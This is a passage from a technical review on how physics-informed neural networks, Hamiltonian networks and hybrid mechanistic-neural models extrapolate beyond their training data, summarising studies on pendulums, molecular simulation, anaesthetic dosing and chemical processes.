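Fesser and colleagues also tried transfer learning. They trained one network on Burgers' equation with three different viscosities, froze all its layers except the last, and refitted that layer to a fourth viscosity. This reduced the extrapolation error by 82 per cent on average when the earlier training covered the whole period up to t = 1, but that network had already been trained on similar equations at the test times. When the earlier training also stopped at t = 0.5, the reduction was 51 per cent, which is the better estimate of the gain in true extrapolation. Both versions fitted the training period worse than a network trained from scratch, with more than ten times the loss.

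### Two later attempts at a remedy

In *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions*, Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2025) worked with one equation at a time. They trained a PINN up to t = 0.5, found the points between 0.5 and 0.8 where it violated the equation most, and retrained the last layer on 80 of them. They also gave that layer an adjustable activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies. They tested the network on t = 0.8 to 1.

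| Equation | Ordinary PINN | Retrained last layer only | Retrained, with the best activation function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen–Cahn | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Korteweg–de Vries (shallow-water waves) | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Burgers | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

On average, the full method reduced the error relative to the size of the solution by 40 per cent and the mean absolute error by 50 per cent. Retraining alone accounts for only 11 to 15 per cent, and much of the rest comes from the activation function. The best activation function differed between equations, so a user with a new equation would first have to find it. The full method also beat three published PINN variants, with a relative error of 0.12 on the Allen–Cahn equation against 0.14 to 0.18.

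The method extrapolates over a shorter interval than the training period suggests, because it had information up to t = 0.8, where the test window starts. The retraining used the equation up to that time, and the first phase stopped when the error against the true solution between 0.5 and 0.8 was lowest. Another useful baseline would be an ordinary PINN with collocation points up to 0.8 from the start of training.

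Yadav, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework*, studied heat flow in a rod with one end suddenly heated, a problem with an exact solution. The training data covered scaled times from 0.001 to 0.009, and the main tests were just outside that range, at 0.0009 and 0.0091. The researchers scored forecasts by R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than predicting the average temperature.

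| Model | R² at the earlier time | R² at the later time |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network without the equation | 0.818 | 0.988 |
| Ordinary PINN | 0.604 | 0.969 |
| Modified PINN | 0.9997 | 0.99995 |

The ordinary PINN did worse than the network without the equation, both forwards and backwards in time. This gives no evidence that the penalty helped, but it does not show that the penalty did harm, because the two models also differ in design. Both models did worse at the earlier time than at the later one. Heat flow smooths out sharp differences in temperature, so a model that works backwards has to reconstruct detail that later data barely contain.

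The modified PINN matched the temperatures at the ends of the rod exactly and took the logarithm of time as input. Yadav and colleagues also placed collocation points before time 0.001 and imposed the starting temperature near time zero. The test at 0.0009 therefore lay between a known starting state and the data, in a region where training enforced the equation. The high score shows that a PINN can fill such a gap accurately, but it is not evidence that the penalty works beyond the collocation points.

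### Can the user see a failure coming?

Patkhedkar and colleagues built their inspection tool to test whether parts of a PINN correspond to physical quantities, and whether they still do outside the training range. They trained a network on Burgers' equation up to t = 1. The tool slightly enlarges the weights of one layer at a time and records which layer most affects each of seven quantities, such as velocity or viscosity. They repeated this 100 times with random changes of different sizes.

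Between t = 1 and 2, the error rose from 4 to 32 per cent, and only one of the seven quantities still had the same most influential layer. But a change of layer is a poor sign that the network is extrapolating, because only two of the seven quantities kept theirs between t = 0.5 and 0.8, well inside the training period, where the network violated the equation less than it did over the whole period. The matches between quantities and layers were also weak to begin with. For most quantities, the top layer ranked first of the seven layers in only 23 to 35 of the 100 trials. Viscosity had a clearer match, but changing that layer usually moved the output in the wrong direction. The study covers one trained network for this equation and gives little reason to think that the penalty had created a stable internal copy of the law.

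The residual gives a simpler warning, because anyone who has the equation can compute it at any time without measurements. In the Burgers network, the mean squared residual rose from 0.0002 inside the training period to 0.33 between t = 1 and t = 2. Fesser and colleagues also saw the residual grow exponentially beyond the training period, along with the error. A black-box network fitted to the same data has no such check built in, but anyone with the equation can add one afterwards if the network's output can be differentiated.

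If the equation is right, a large residual shows that a forecast is wrong, but a small average residual does not show that it is correct. In Howard and colleagues' pendulum example, the forecast wrongly comes to rest and leaves no residual afterwards, so the user has to look for the brief violation just before the motion stops. The residual can in principle also give an upper bound on the error, because the equation determines how a small error grows. But that bound may be too wide to be useful, since a small error near the upright position of a one-metre pendulum grows about 23-fold every second.

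## Which part of a built-in law of mechanics does the work?

Unlike a PINN, the energy-based network from the pendulum example obeys its law of mechanics in every motion it can produce. The best-known version comes from Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. From a position q and a momentum p (for a simple object, mass times velocity), it computes one energy-like number, H, whose slopes give the motion:

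dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Training compares these two rates with the measured ones, so nobody has to supply the energy. For a frictionless pendulum, in suitable units, the correct energy is H = p²/2 + w²(1 − cos q), which gives dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −w² sin q.

Whatever H the network has learned, it stays constant along the predicted path. By the chain rule,

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt) = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

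This holds even for an untrained network, apart from small errors made by the numerical solver. Greydanus and colleagues compared their design with a plain network of the same size that returned the two rates directly. Both networks fitted the test data about equally well on a simulated spring and a simulated pendulum. But in long forecasts, the plain network's energy drifted, while the Hamiltonian network's stayed close to the true value. The conservation law seemed to explain this difference.

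But the learned H differs from the true energy. Suppose the true energy of a mass on a spring is (q² + p²)/2 and the network has learned (q² + 1.1p²)/2. A forecast that starts from rest at q = 1 keeps the learned H at 0.5. When the mass passes the centre, q is 0 and p² is 1/1.1, so the true energy has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.45.

*Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) derives a limit on this error that applies to any model. If the predicted rates are never wrong by more than δ, the error in the true energy after a time T is at most T × δ × (the steepest slope of the true H). A Hamiltonian network also obeys a second limit, which does not grow with time. The gap between the learned and the true H can change by at most δ per unit of distance, so inside a ball of width D the energy error never exceeds δD. This second limit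 helps only if the network is accurate throughout the ball. Training fits the slopes only at states in the data, and elsewhere the learned H may be far off.

### Taking the network apart

A Hamiltonian network differs from a plain neural ODE in several ways, and Gruver and colleagues tested these differences separately. They simulated two families of frictionless systems. In the chain pendulums, several rods hang from one another and angles describe the state. In the spring pendulums, springs join the weights and x and y coordinates describe the state. They trained each model from five random seeds and ran forecasts 20 times as long as the training runs.

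They first plotted each model's error in the true energy against its error in the predicted state. Hamiltonian networks and neural ODEs fell along the same line, so a model's energy error could be predicted from its state error, and knowing its architecture added almost nothing. For both, the energy error also grew roughly in proportion to time. The plot alone doesn't settle the question, because getting the energy right might itself reduce a model's state error.

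A more direct test concerned the symplectic property. For a pendulum, this property means that the motion preserves areas in the plane of position q and momentum p. Suppose many pendulums are released at slightly different angles and speeds, so that their states fill a small rectangle in this plane. The rectangle stretches and bends as they swing, but without friction its area never changes. The equation for this condition is ∂(dq/dt)/∂q + ∂(dp/dt)/∂p = 0, and systems with more coordinates have to satisfy a stronger version. If a motion satisfies the condition for its system everywhere, some H generates it. Gruver and colleagues could therefore push a neural ODE towards Hamiltonian motion by adding the size of any violation to its loss, without computing H.

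Penalizing violations of symplecticity gave no real benefit, even at the best penalty weight. Models with very small violations did not forecast consistently better, and they tended to do worse in systems with more than a couple of degrees of freedom. Since symplectic motion also conserves some Hamiltonian H, this result counts against both popular explanations, symplecticity and energy conservation.

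What did help was the fact that position changes only through velocity. A plain neural ODE has to learn this from data, and it may predict that an angle grows by 1.9 radians per second when the angular speed is 2. Gruver and colleagues built a second-order version, which sets dq/dt = v and learns only the acceleration. This change alone closed most of the gap to the Hamiltonian networks. Many Hamiltonian networks already contain the same fact, because their designers split H into kinetic and potential energy:

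H = ½ pᵀM⁻¹(q)p + V(q), and therefore dq/dt = M⁻¹(q)p,

where M describes the masses. Networks without the split did much worse, although they were just as symplectic and conserved their learned H just as well.

The choice of coordinates explained most of the rest. On the spring pendulums the second-order neural ODE did as well as the Hamiltonian network or slightly better, but on the chain pendulums it remained behind. For two rods of unit length with unit weights at their ends, the energy in terms of angles is

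H = [p₁² + 2p₂² − 2p₁p₂ cos(q₁ − q₂)] / [2 + 2 sin²(q₁ − q₂)] − g(2 cos q₁ + cos q₂).

A network that learns H must approximate this expression, while one that learns accelerations must approximate the expression's derivatives, which contain many more terms. In x and y coordinates, the kinetic energy is a plain sum of squares, and H is no longer much simpler than the forces. On this account, the Hamiltonian network's remaining advantage on chains comes from having an easier function to learn.

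Results were similar for a gyroscope, but the plain neural ODE beat both of the more structured models on a pendulum swinging over magnets and on a rotor. Gruver and colleagues suspect that Hamiltonian networks are hard to train stably on such systems, but that would not explain why the second-order model also did worse.

### When the system loses energy

Friction shrinks areas in the plane of position and momentum. With a = 0.2, the states of a group of damped pendulums cover only about 14 per cent of their original area after ten seconds. No choice of H in the two equations above can reproduce this shrinkage. When Greydanus and colleagues trained their network on measurements from a real pendulum, it therefore predicted a nearly constant energy while the pendulum was slowly losing energy. As with the frictionless simulator, we can at least foresee the direction of the error.

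Gruver and colleagues added drag to simulated pendulums and found that Hamiltonian networks without a term for outside forces fitted the data poorly. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that such networks have little difficulty fitting pendulums with drag, so the size of the problem is unclear. A Hamiltonian network with a force term did well, but the second-order neural ODE matched it with a fraction of the parameters and computing time. The second-order assumption is true with or without friction, and they also found it useful for simulated robots.

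A claim that physics improved a forecast therefore needs a comparison with a model that has only the simplest part of the physics. Many papers lack this comparison. *Velocity-Inferred Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) credits symplectic structure with steadier pendulum forecasts, but compares its model with a plain network. *Stochastic Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2026) also uses a plain network as the baseline when it reports a tenfold gain in long-term accuracy on noisy oscillators. In these experiments, the researchers supplied the matrix that links position to momentum. In both papers, a second-order model might have achieved much of the gain.

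### Adding and removing assumptions

Port-Hamiltonian models extend the Hamiltonian form to friction and outside forcing:

dx/dt = (J − R)∇H + Gu.

Here ∇H is the list of slopes of H, J moves energy around inside the system, R removes it, and G lets an outside input u supply or withdraw it. The damped pendulum fits this form if R contains the friction coefficient a. When u is zero, H can fall or stay constant but cannot rise. The modeller may still need to know something about the losses. *PHDME* (Tan, Givens and colleagues, 2026), for example, estimates the coefficients from data but assumes the type of friction is known.

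Ruling out a rise in H is not enough for good extrapolation, as Roth, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. Using measurements from two connected water tanks fed by a pump, they trained 20 copies each of a neural ODE, a port-Hamiltonian network and a version whose H had to be bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. They then used the models to predict the water levels with the pump off for 400 seconds. The bowl-shaped version correctly predicted that the tanks would empty, because its designers had placed the lowest point of H at the empty state. The other two types gave a range of answers, including water levels that oscillated. A falling H leads to an empty tank only if H is lowest when the tank is empty. When the location of the lowest point was learned from the data instead, it was near zero in all 20 copies, between −0.2 and 0.4 volts on the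 level sensor. Assuming a single lowest point excludes any system with two resting states, such as the Duffing oscillator.

At energies higher than those in training, the form of H matters more than the Hamiltonian equations. *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition* (Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette, 2026) compares a Hamiltonian model that learns all of H with one network to a new design that splits H into kinetic and potential energy and builds each from small local functions. The table gives the squared forecast error as a share of the natural spread of the motion, so 1 is about as bad as always predicting the average.

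| System | Single H, training energies | Single H, higher energies | Split and local H, training energies | Split and local H, higher energies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.00003 | 1.3 | 0.00000004 | 0.00000003 |
| Double pendulum | 0.04 | 1.7 | 0.000003 | 0.000008 |
| Chain of eight masses | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.005 | 0.065 |

A pendulum with more energy than any in training spins faster, so its momentum p lies outside the training range. The single network has to extrapolate its dependence on p, whereas the split design has a p² term built in. In the chain, one small function describes every spring, so even if the total energy is new, each spring's stretch may be within the range the function was trained on. At training energies, removing the local functions raised the error on the chain about elevenfold, and removing the split raised it about eightfold. The experiment supports Gruver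 and colleagues' view that the split matters. It does not show whether the Hamiltonian equations add any benefit beyond the split, because all these models are Hamiltonian or symplectic.

One reason a split between kinetic and potential energy can help is that it allows measurements to be recombined, as Khoo, Wu and colleagues (2024) do in *Separable Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. If the kinetic energy depends only on p and the potential energy only on q, then dq/dt depends only on p and dp/dt only on q. Measurements at (q₁, p₁) and (q₂, p₂) therefore also give the correct rates at (q₁, p₂) and (q₂, p₁), which nobody measured. In this way, 410 measurements can yield up to 167,690 additional data points, although none has a momentum larger than the largest one measured.

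*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (Wang, Priye and colleagues, 2026) applied the method of removing one assumption at a time to three larger simulations: charged particles in a ring, an electromagnetic grid and shallow water. The ring forecasts ran for 50,000 steps, a hundred times the length of a training run. A model that only conserved a learned energy diverged, but its forecasts stayed bounded once the energy was also required to grow towards extreme states, as in Roth and colleagues' bowl. When models met this requirement but learned the field's force on the particles separately from the particles' effect on the field, a small mismatch between the two added energy in every cycle, and only one of five trained models stayed bounded.

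Predicting behavior at new parameter values required a different assumption, which Trede and colleagues also make, that the parameter multiplies one part of the law. With this assumption, the water model predicted the effect of raising gravity from 1 to 1.5 almost perfectly. Without it, the model's predictions stayed bounded, but their error was about as large as the motion itself. Wang and colleagues also predicted where their models would fail. When they changed an exponent in the pressure law, for which they had supplied no such rule, the error rose about a billionfold. A user who knows the built-in structure can therefore tell in advance for which parameter changes to distrust the model.

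### Long simulations of molecules

Energy conservation matters much more when chemists simulate molecules. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, compared two versions of a network for liquid water. One predicted the atoms' energy and calculated the forces from its gradient, while the other predicted the forces directly. Both simulations moved the atoms by Newton's law, so both had the second-order structure that explained most of the gain on pendulums.

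The direct forces had errors only about 30 per cent larger, but they made the simulated water heat up by about 7 degrees per picosecond, while the temperature in the other simulation fluctuated around its starting value. The length of the runs probably explains much of the contrast with the pendulums, since a nanosecond takes around a million or more steps and a small but steady gain of energy adds up. Chemists also care less about the exact path of each atom than about averages such as the temperature, which depend directly on the energy.

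This problem may not show up in test errors. According to the review *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), networks that predict forces directly sometimes have lower errors on standard benchmarks than those that derive them from an energy. *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (2025) found that the direct approach caused significant energy drift in simulations, and therefore uses energy-derived forces.

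Correcting the temperature from outside only partly solves the problem. When Bigi and colleagues rescaled all the atoms' velocities together, the average temperature came within 1 per cent of its target, but the oxygen atoms were still about 10 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms about 4 degrees too cold. They got better results by using the direct forces for most steps and correcting them with the energy-derived forces at every eighth step. This almost exactly reproduced the results of a fully energy-conserving simulation and took only about 20 per cent longer than using direct forces alone.

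The symplectic property made no difference to the pendulum forecasts, but it also helped here. In *Learning the action for long-time-step simulations of molecular dynamics*, Bigi, Spies and Ceriotti (2025) trained networks to jump ahead by 2 femtoseconds in water, eight times the usual step in their reference simulations. With an unconstrained network, the energy drifted, and oxygen and hydrogen had different temperatures. Both errors shrank as they applied more rounds of a correction that makes the jumps symplectic. The correction mattered less in supercooled germanium telluride, because the uncorrected network already predicted the slow fall in potential energy almost to within the statistical error.

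## Do hybrid models hold up when conditions change?

A Hamiltonian network contains the general form of mechanics and has to learn everything particular to one system. A hybrid model starts from a particular equation that the modeller already trusts, and a network supplies what the equation leaves out:

dx/dt = f(x; p) + NN(x).

Here f is the known equation (for the pendulum, the frictionless one) and p stands for its parameters (for the pendulum, w).

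Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto give a more general form, dx/dt = f(x, p, NN(x)), in which the network's output can enter the equation anywhere, so it can also replace a term or supply a parameter. In each case, unlike in a PINN, the known part of the equation applies exactly at every step of a forecast.

### Fitting the two parts together

To fit a hybrid, the computer starts with a guess for p and small random weights in the network. A numerical solver solves the combined equation forward in time from a measured starting state, and the loss measures how far the resulting path is from the measurements. Each step of the solver is ordinary arithmetic, so the chain rule gives the effect of each parameter and weight on the loss. The computer adjusts them all slightly to reduce the loss, then solves the equation again. The fit uses the missing force's effect on the path, so nobody has to measure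 the force itself.

A hybrid model can fit the data equally well with different splits between the known equation and the learned correction. For a pendulum with w = 2 and a = 0.2, a known part with w = 2 and a correction of −0.2v gives the right acceleration. So does a known part with w = 1.5 and a correction of −1.75 sin θ − 0.2v, because 1.5² + 1.75 = 2². In the second model, the network supplies almost half of the gravity term, and its share will be accurate only at angles like those in the data.

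APHYNITY, the method of Yin and colleagues, picks the split with the smallest correction that still reproduces the data. Suppose the data cover ten seconds after a release from rest at half a radian, and the size of the correction is its average square over that motion. Minimizing the correction then gives a w of about 1.99. This is close to 2 because gravity depends on the angle and friction on the speed, which are almost uncorrelated over several swings. If the missing force were a weak spring at the pivot, which pulls nearly in proportion to sin θ, the smallest correction would leave out most of the spring's force, and a wrong value of w would account for it instead.

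Le Guen's *Deep augmented physical models* reports errors for a simulated damped pendulum. The frictionless equation alone got the period wrong by 5.7 per cent. Adding an unrestricted network reduced the squared forecast error by a quarter but raised the error in the period to 12.4 per cent. APHYNITY got the period wrong by 1.4 per cent, and its forecast error was less than a fifth of the unrestricted hybrid's.

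### When the network that estimates the parameters fails

These figures measure how well a hybrid describes the kind of pendulum it was fitted to. Someone with hundreds of different pendulums would want a single model that estimates each one's parameters from a few seconds of its motion. A common design adds a second network, the encoder, which takes a recording of the motion and returns the parameters. *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation* (Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues, 2022) showed that the encoder can ruin the extrapolation.

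The pendulum equation is valid for any w, but the encoder is a black-box network trained on a limited range of w. If it receives a recording of a slower pendulum than any in training, it may return the wrong w, and the forecast will then be wrong even though the solver works correctly.

Wehenkel and colleagues tested this on three simulated systems, each with part of its physics missing from the built-in equation.

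- The pendulum's equation left out friction. Training covered values of w from 1.5 to 3.1, and the tests used 0.5 to 1.5.
- The equation for an electric circuit left out the resistor. The tests used larger inductors and mostly larger capacitors than the training did.
- Two substances spread over a grid and reacted with each other, and the equation covered only the spreading. In the tests, one of them spread up to twice as fast as in any training run.

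In the pendulum test, the encoder received five seconds of motion and the model forecast the next fifteen. A small swing takes 2.0 to 4.2 seconds for the training pendulums and up to 12.6 seconds for the test pendulums, so the encoder sometimes received less than half a swing.

Wehenkel and colleagues repaired the encoder with a method they call expert augmentation, which uses the hybrid as a simulator. After ordinary training, they froze the correction term and drew new values of w from a wider range, 0.5 to 3.5. They combined each value with the friction inferred for one of the training pendulums and solved the hybrid equation. They knew the exact w behind each simulated recording, so they could retrain the encoder on these labelled examples alongside the original data.

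They applied it to APHYNITY and to a second method, the hybrid variational autoencoder (HVAE), whose encoder returns a probability distribution over the parameters. The table gives typical squared errors over ten training runs, converted from the average logarithms in the paper.

| System | APHYNITY, familiar parameters | APHYNITY, new parameters | APHYNITY retrained, new parameters | HVAE, new parameters | HVAE retrained, new parameters |
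|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Circuit | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Spreading and reaction | 0.06 | 2.7 | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.03 |

On the pendulum and the reacting substances, retraining brought APHYNITY's error back down to about its level for familiar parameters, or lower. Error fell most for the reacting substances, roughly 50-fold with APHYNITY and 80-fold with HVAE. Wehenkel and colleagues put the largest reduction at about 100-fold.

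Results for the circuit improved little with one method and not at all with the other. The circuit's inductance and capacitance are hard to determine from the recordings, and HVAE's estimates of them were wrong by about 120 per cent on average even within the training range. Wehenkel and colleagues conclude that the learned correction was also inexact, so the simulated recordings contain the same errors.

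The remedy requires someone to choose the wider range in advance, and in these tests that range included the test values. The retrained encoder therefore no longer had to extrapolate. The extrapolation happened earlier, when the equation was used to generate the new recordings. The remedy also widens the range only for parameters of the known equation. When the friction was also new, up to twice the highest value in training, retrained models still did better than the originals, but their advantage shrank as the friction moved further from the training range.

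### A real double pendulum

The simulated tests compared the hybrids only with a forecast of the average value, so they do not show whether a hybrid beats a black-box network. Wehenkel and colleagues made that comparison on 21 videos of a real double pendulum, each about 40 seconds long. They trained on clips from the last 16 seconds of each video, when friction had slowed the pendulum, and tested on clips from the first 12 seconds, when it moved much faster. The test clips therefore had larger magnitudes and new starting states.

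The built-in equation described a frictionless double pendulum. The encoder estimated the two starting speeds from a tenth of a second of video, and the model then predicted the angles over a fifth of a second. APHYNITY with the retrained encoder had a lower error than either the equation or a neural ODE alone, on both slow and fast clips. On the fast clips, retraining the encoder reduced the error in the estimated speeds by up to half. HVAE became numerically unstable during training and needed at least a retrained encoder to match the neural ODE.

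This is good evidence for the equation but weaker evidence for the correction term. A pendulum that is still swinging after 40 seconds loses little energy in a fifth of a second, so the test probably depended more on estimating the speeds correctly than on learning the friction.

### Unfamiliar forces and doses

In the double pendulum nothing pushed the system from outside. Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, studied what happens when someone intervenes more strongly than in the training data. Their first system was a simulated heavy cylinder that swings from one end while a constant torque τ pushes it. The built-in equation was that of a point mass m on a rod of length l, with two learned corrections:

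dv/dt = −(g/l) sin θ + τ/(ml²) + G₁(θ, v) + G₂(θ, v) × τ.

To keep the equation in use, they trained an encoder for m and l on simulations from the point-mass equation and froze it before fitting the networks, rather than relying on a small correction. They warn that if both parts train at once, the network can fit the data by itself and leave the equation unused.

Training used torques from 10 to 12, and the first test included torques up to 13.5. At familiar torques, the hybrid and a neural ODE were about equally accurate. Both were less accurate at the new torques, but the neural ODE got worse by more. The equation alone was the least accurate throughout. In a second test, the torque dropped to as little as 6 halfway through the run. The further the new torque was from the training values, the larger the hybrid's advantage.

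This result may partly reflect how the two models handle torque. The hybrid's networks never receive the torque τ as an input. Instead, the model multiplies G₂ by τ, so the torque's effect is linear by construction, as it is for the cylinder. The neural ODE takes the torque as an ordinary input and has to extrapolate its effect. A neural ODE with the same multiplication but no pendulum equation might have done just as well, much as second-order networks matched Hamiltonian ones.

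The built-in equation is also less wrong than it looks, because a swinging cylinder and a point mass both obey dv/dt = −A sin θ + Bτ for some constants A and B. For example, a cylinder in the middle of the simulated range, with a length of 4.25 metres, a radius of 2.25 metres and a mass of 3.75 kilograms, moves exactly like a point mass of 2.3 kilograms on a rod of 3.4 metres. The equation did badly on its own because the encoder supplied unsuitable values for the mass m and rod length l. The networks corrected for those values rather than for missing physics.

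The second system is closer to a real decision. Propofol is an anaesthetic, and an infusion pump has to choose a dose that brings its concentration in the brain to a target. The standard equations divide the body into blood, muscle and fat. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the amounts of drug in each, and u is the infusion rate, then

dA₁/dt = −(k₁₀ + k₁₂ + k₁₃)A₁ + k₂₁A₂ + k₃₁A₃ + u,

where the k's are transfer rates that depend on the patient. Another equation makes the brain concentration follow the blood concentration with a delay.

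Meir and colleagues built a 1998 version of the equations, based on 24 volunteers, into their networks and simulated the true outcomes with a 2018 version based on about 1,000 people. The ages, weights and heights came from 12,155 real hospital patients. The networks trained only on patients aged 60 or under with a body mass index of 30 or less. They were scored by the percentage difference between the chosen dose and the best one.

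| Patients | Lowest dose error | Highest dose error |
|---|---|---|
| Like those in training | Neural ODE | Equation alone |
| Older or heavier | Hybrid | Equation alone |
| Both older and heavier | Hybrid | Neural ODE |

The neural ODE thus went from best to worst as the patients became less like those it was trained on. But the equation's form may not explain all of the hybrid's advantage. The hybrid also tracked the drug in muscle and fat, while the neural ODE tracked only the blood and brain concentrations. And the hybrid's built-in constants came from 24 volunteers aged 26 to 81, so they already contained information about ages missing from the networks' training data. That is a real benefit of using an established equation, but it comes from additional data as well as from the equation's form.

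Beck, Deistler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs*, changed the forcing on a nerve cell. In the standard equations, the cell's voltage V responds to currents through several kinds of channel, and each channel has gates that open and close according to

dx/dt = (x∞(V) − x)/τ(V).

Here x is the degree to which a gate is open, x∞ is the value it approaches at a given voltage, and τ now stands for the time it takes to do so. Beck and colleagues simulated a cell, removed the potassium channel from the equations and used a network to supply the curves x∞ and τ. They trained the network on a single voltage recording, made with an injected current of 15 picoamperes. The hybrid reproduced the cell's spikes at currents from 9 to 21 picoamperes, and for a stimulus twice as long as the training stimulus.

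The injected current appears only in the known part of the equation, which needs no extrapolation to handle a new value. The spikes probably also pass through similar voltages at each current, so the inputs to the learned curves stay within their training range. The learned curves departed from the true ones at very high and very low voltages, which the cell seldom reached.

Without noise, 17 of 20 fitting runs got the voltage right to within 2 millivolts, but only 10 did when Beck and colleagues perturbed the parameters of the known channels most strongly. Their main comparisons don't include a black-box network, so the study shows that a hybrid can extrapolate in this way but not that it does so better than a black-box network would.

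### How flexible should the correction be?

Both of these studies used networks as corrections. Villumsen, Huusom and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Extrapolation of Modular Hybrid Process Models for Pilot-Scale Batch Separation Processes*, asked whether something simpler would do, and used real measurements. Their system was a tank in which 150 to 200 kilograms of citric acid solution boil under low pressure until crystals form. In the built-in equation, the evaporation rate is

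k × (vapour pressure of the solution − pressure in the tank),

and the temperature follows from the heat that the steam supplies and the heat that evaporation removes. The linear correction multiplies the evaporation and heating rates by factors that depend linearly on the temperature and the water content. The network correction uses a small network for the factors.

They withheld each of the seven batches in turn, chose and trained every model on the other six, and predicted the withheld batch from its initial conditions. The losses in the table are in hundredths, and the ± figures are standard deviations over the withheld batches.

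| Model | Training loss | Loss on the withheld batch |
|---|---|---|
| Equation alone | 2.77 | 3.32 ± 1.01 |
| Linear correction | 1.85 | 1.88 ± 0.61 |
| Network correction | 1.79 | 2.27 ± 1.96 |
| Networks in place of both rates | 1.20 | 2.91 ± 2.77 |
| Polynomials for the vapour and steam curves | 2.33 | 13.4 ± 2.49 |

Among the first four models, the most flexible one had the lowest training loss and the most variable test loss. The linear correction did best on withheld batches, where it was almost as accurate as in training. Its lead over the network correction was small compared with the variation between batches, so seven batches are too few to show which is more accurate. It is clearer that the linear correction was steadier, since the network's loss varied three times as much. Villumsen and colleagues also observed that the linear model's errors stayed physically plausible, while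 models with networks could go sharply wrong for no physical reason.

The last row shows that simplicity is not enough. A polynomial is far less flexible than a network, but this one replaced a curve inside the formula for the evaporation rate, which depends on the difference between two similar pressures. If the vapour pressure is 0.16 bar and the tank is at 0.15, a 6 per cent error in the vapour pressure can double the evaporation or stop it, whereas the same error in a factor that multiplies the whole rate would change it by only 6 per cent.

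The better forecasts helped the operator only modestly. Adding the linear correction to the equation reduced the typical error in the predicted time of crystallisation from 8.6 minutes to 6.7 minutes.

### When a network with enough data wins

Chemotherapy reduces the number of platelets in the blood, and doctors want to know how low the count will fall in the next treatment cycle. Steinacker, Kheifetz and Scholz compared forecasts for 360 lymphoma patients in *Developing hybrid mechanistic and data-driven personalized prediction models for platelet dynamics* (2025). They fitted each model to one patient at a time, using one to five cycles, and predicted the remaining cycles.

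The basic equation describes cells moving from the bone marrow through three stages of maturation into the blood. A feedback factor, (C₀/C)^γ, speeds up production when the count C falls below its normal level C₀. Biologists understand this feedback poorly, so one hybrid added a network to the factor and another replaced the factor with a network. The hybrids were compared with a recurrent network and several refined equations from other researchers.

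Which model did best depended on the amount of data. For patients with frequent measurements, the recurrent network had the lowest error once it had three cycles to learn from. With sparse measurements or only one or two cycles, a refined equation or a hybrid was usually best or about as good as the best. The hybrids improved on the basic equation and roughly matched the refined ones without their extra biological assumptions.

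The recurrent network also depended on the equation, however. A single patient provides too few measurements to train it, so Steinacker and colleagues first fitted the basic equation to that patient, used it to simulate many treatment schedules, and trained the network on the results. They then trained it on the patient's real counts. Simulated data also supplied the physics to the retrained encoder of Wehenkel and colleagues.

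Conditions also changed fairly little in these tests, because later cycles of the same treatment resemble earlier ones. One patient's fourth cycle began late, and the platelet count rose sharply during the delay. The equations and the hybrid with the added network predicted this rise, but the recurrent network did not. The recurrent network still gave the best forecasts of that patient's low points, which recur in every cycle.

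*Process-Informed Neural Networks* (Wesselkamp, Moser and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar change in forests as the test gets harder. It compares a process-based model, a plain neural network and five combinations of the two at predicting how much carbon trees take up each day. When the test was a new year in the same forest, only one combination beat the plain network. When both the forest and the year were new, the best model used a network to supply the parameters of the process-based model and then corrected its output. Its accuracy hardly fell when the training data shrank from daily to weekly values. However, the error bars overlapped, and researchers had originally developed the process-based model at the test forest, Hyytiälä in Finland.

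Two simulation studies tested hybrids beyond their training period, one with little data and the other over a long run. In *Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics* (2026), a network supplied only one unknown quantity, the effective contribution of the reactive molecules that consume the raw material. With as few as ten data points, the hybrid stayed close to the true course of the reaction after the training period, while two purely data-driven models did not. *The Neural Compiler* (2026) ran a pendulum hybrid for five times its training period. It was steadier than a neural ODE and a plain network, but all three drifted. The hybrid's fitted value for gravity divided by length was also far from the true one, so a hybrid can outperform other models even when a parameter in its equation is wrong.

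### What the successful hybrids share

In the clearest successes, the new condition entered the model through the known equation or a simple multiplication, and the network's own inputs changed little. The current injected into the nerve cell and the torque on the cylinder both entered this way. Wehenkel and colleagues' unrepaired encoder was the opposite case, a black-box network that took in the unfamiliar recordings directly.

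The anaesthetic test does not fit this description as well, since its correction networks received the characteristics of unfamiliar patients. The hybrid may have held up there because its correction was limited. If the known part supplies 90 per cent of a rate of change and the network 10 per cent, a network that is wrong by half changes the total by 5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a black-box network that supplies the whole rate. This protection lasts only while the known part is right and the correction is small. Meir and colleagues therefore recommend hybrids when the equation is relevant but incomplete. If the equation needs very large corrections, a network alone may do better, and if it is already accurate, a learned correction may only add noise.

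A modeller can check both conditions during a forecast, without knowing the outcome, by tracking whether the network's inputs stay within their training range and how much of the rate of change comes from the correction. In the nerve cell, for example, a forecast that spends much of its time at voltages missing from the training recording depends on parts of the learned curves that the data never determined.

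## What happens when the built-in equation is wrong, and do the error bars show it?

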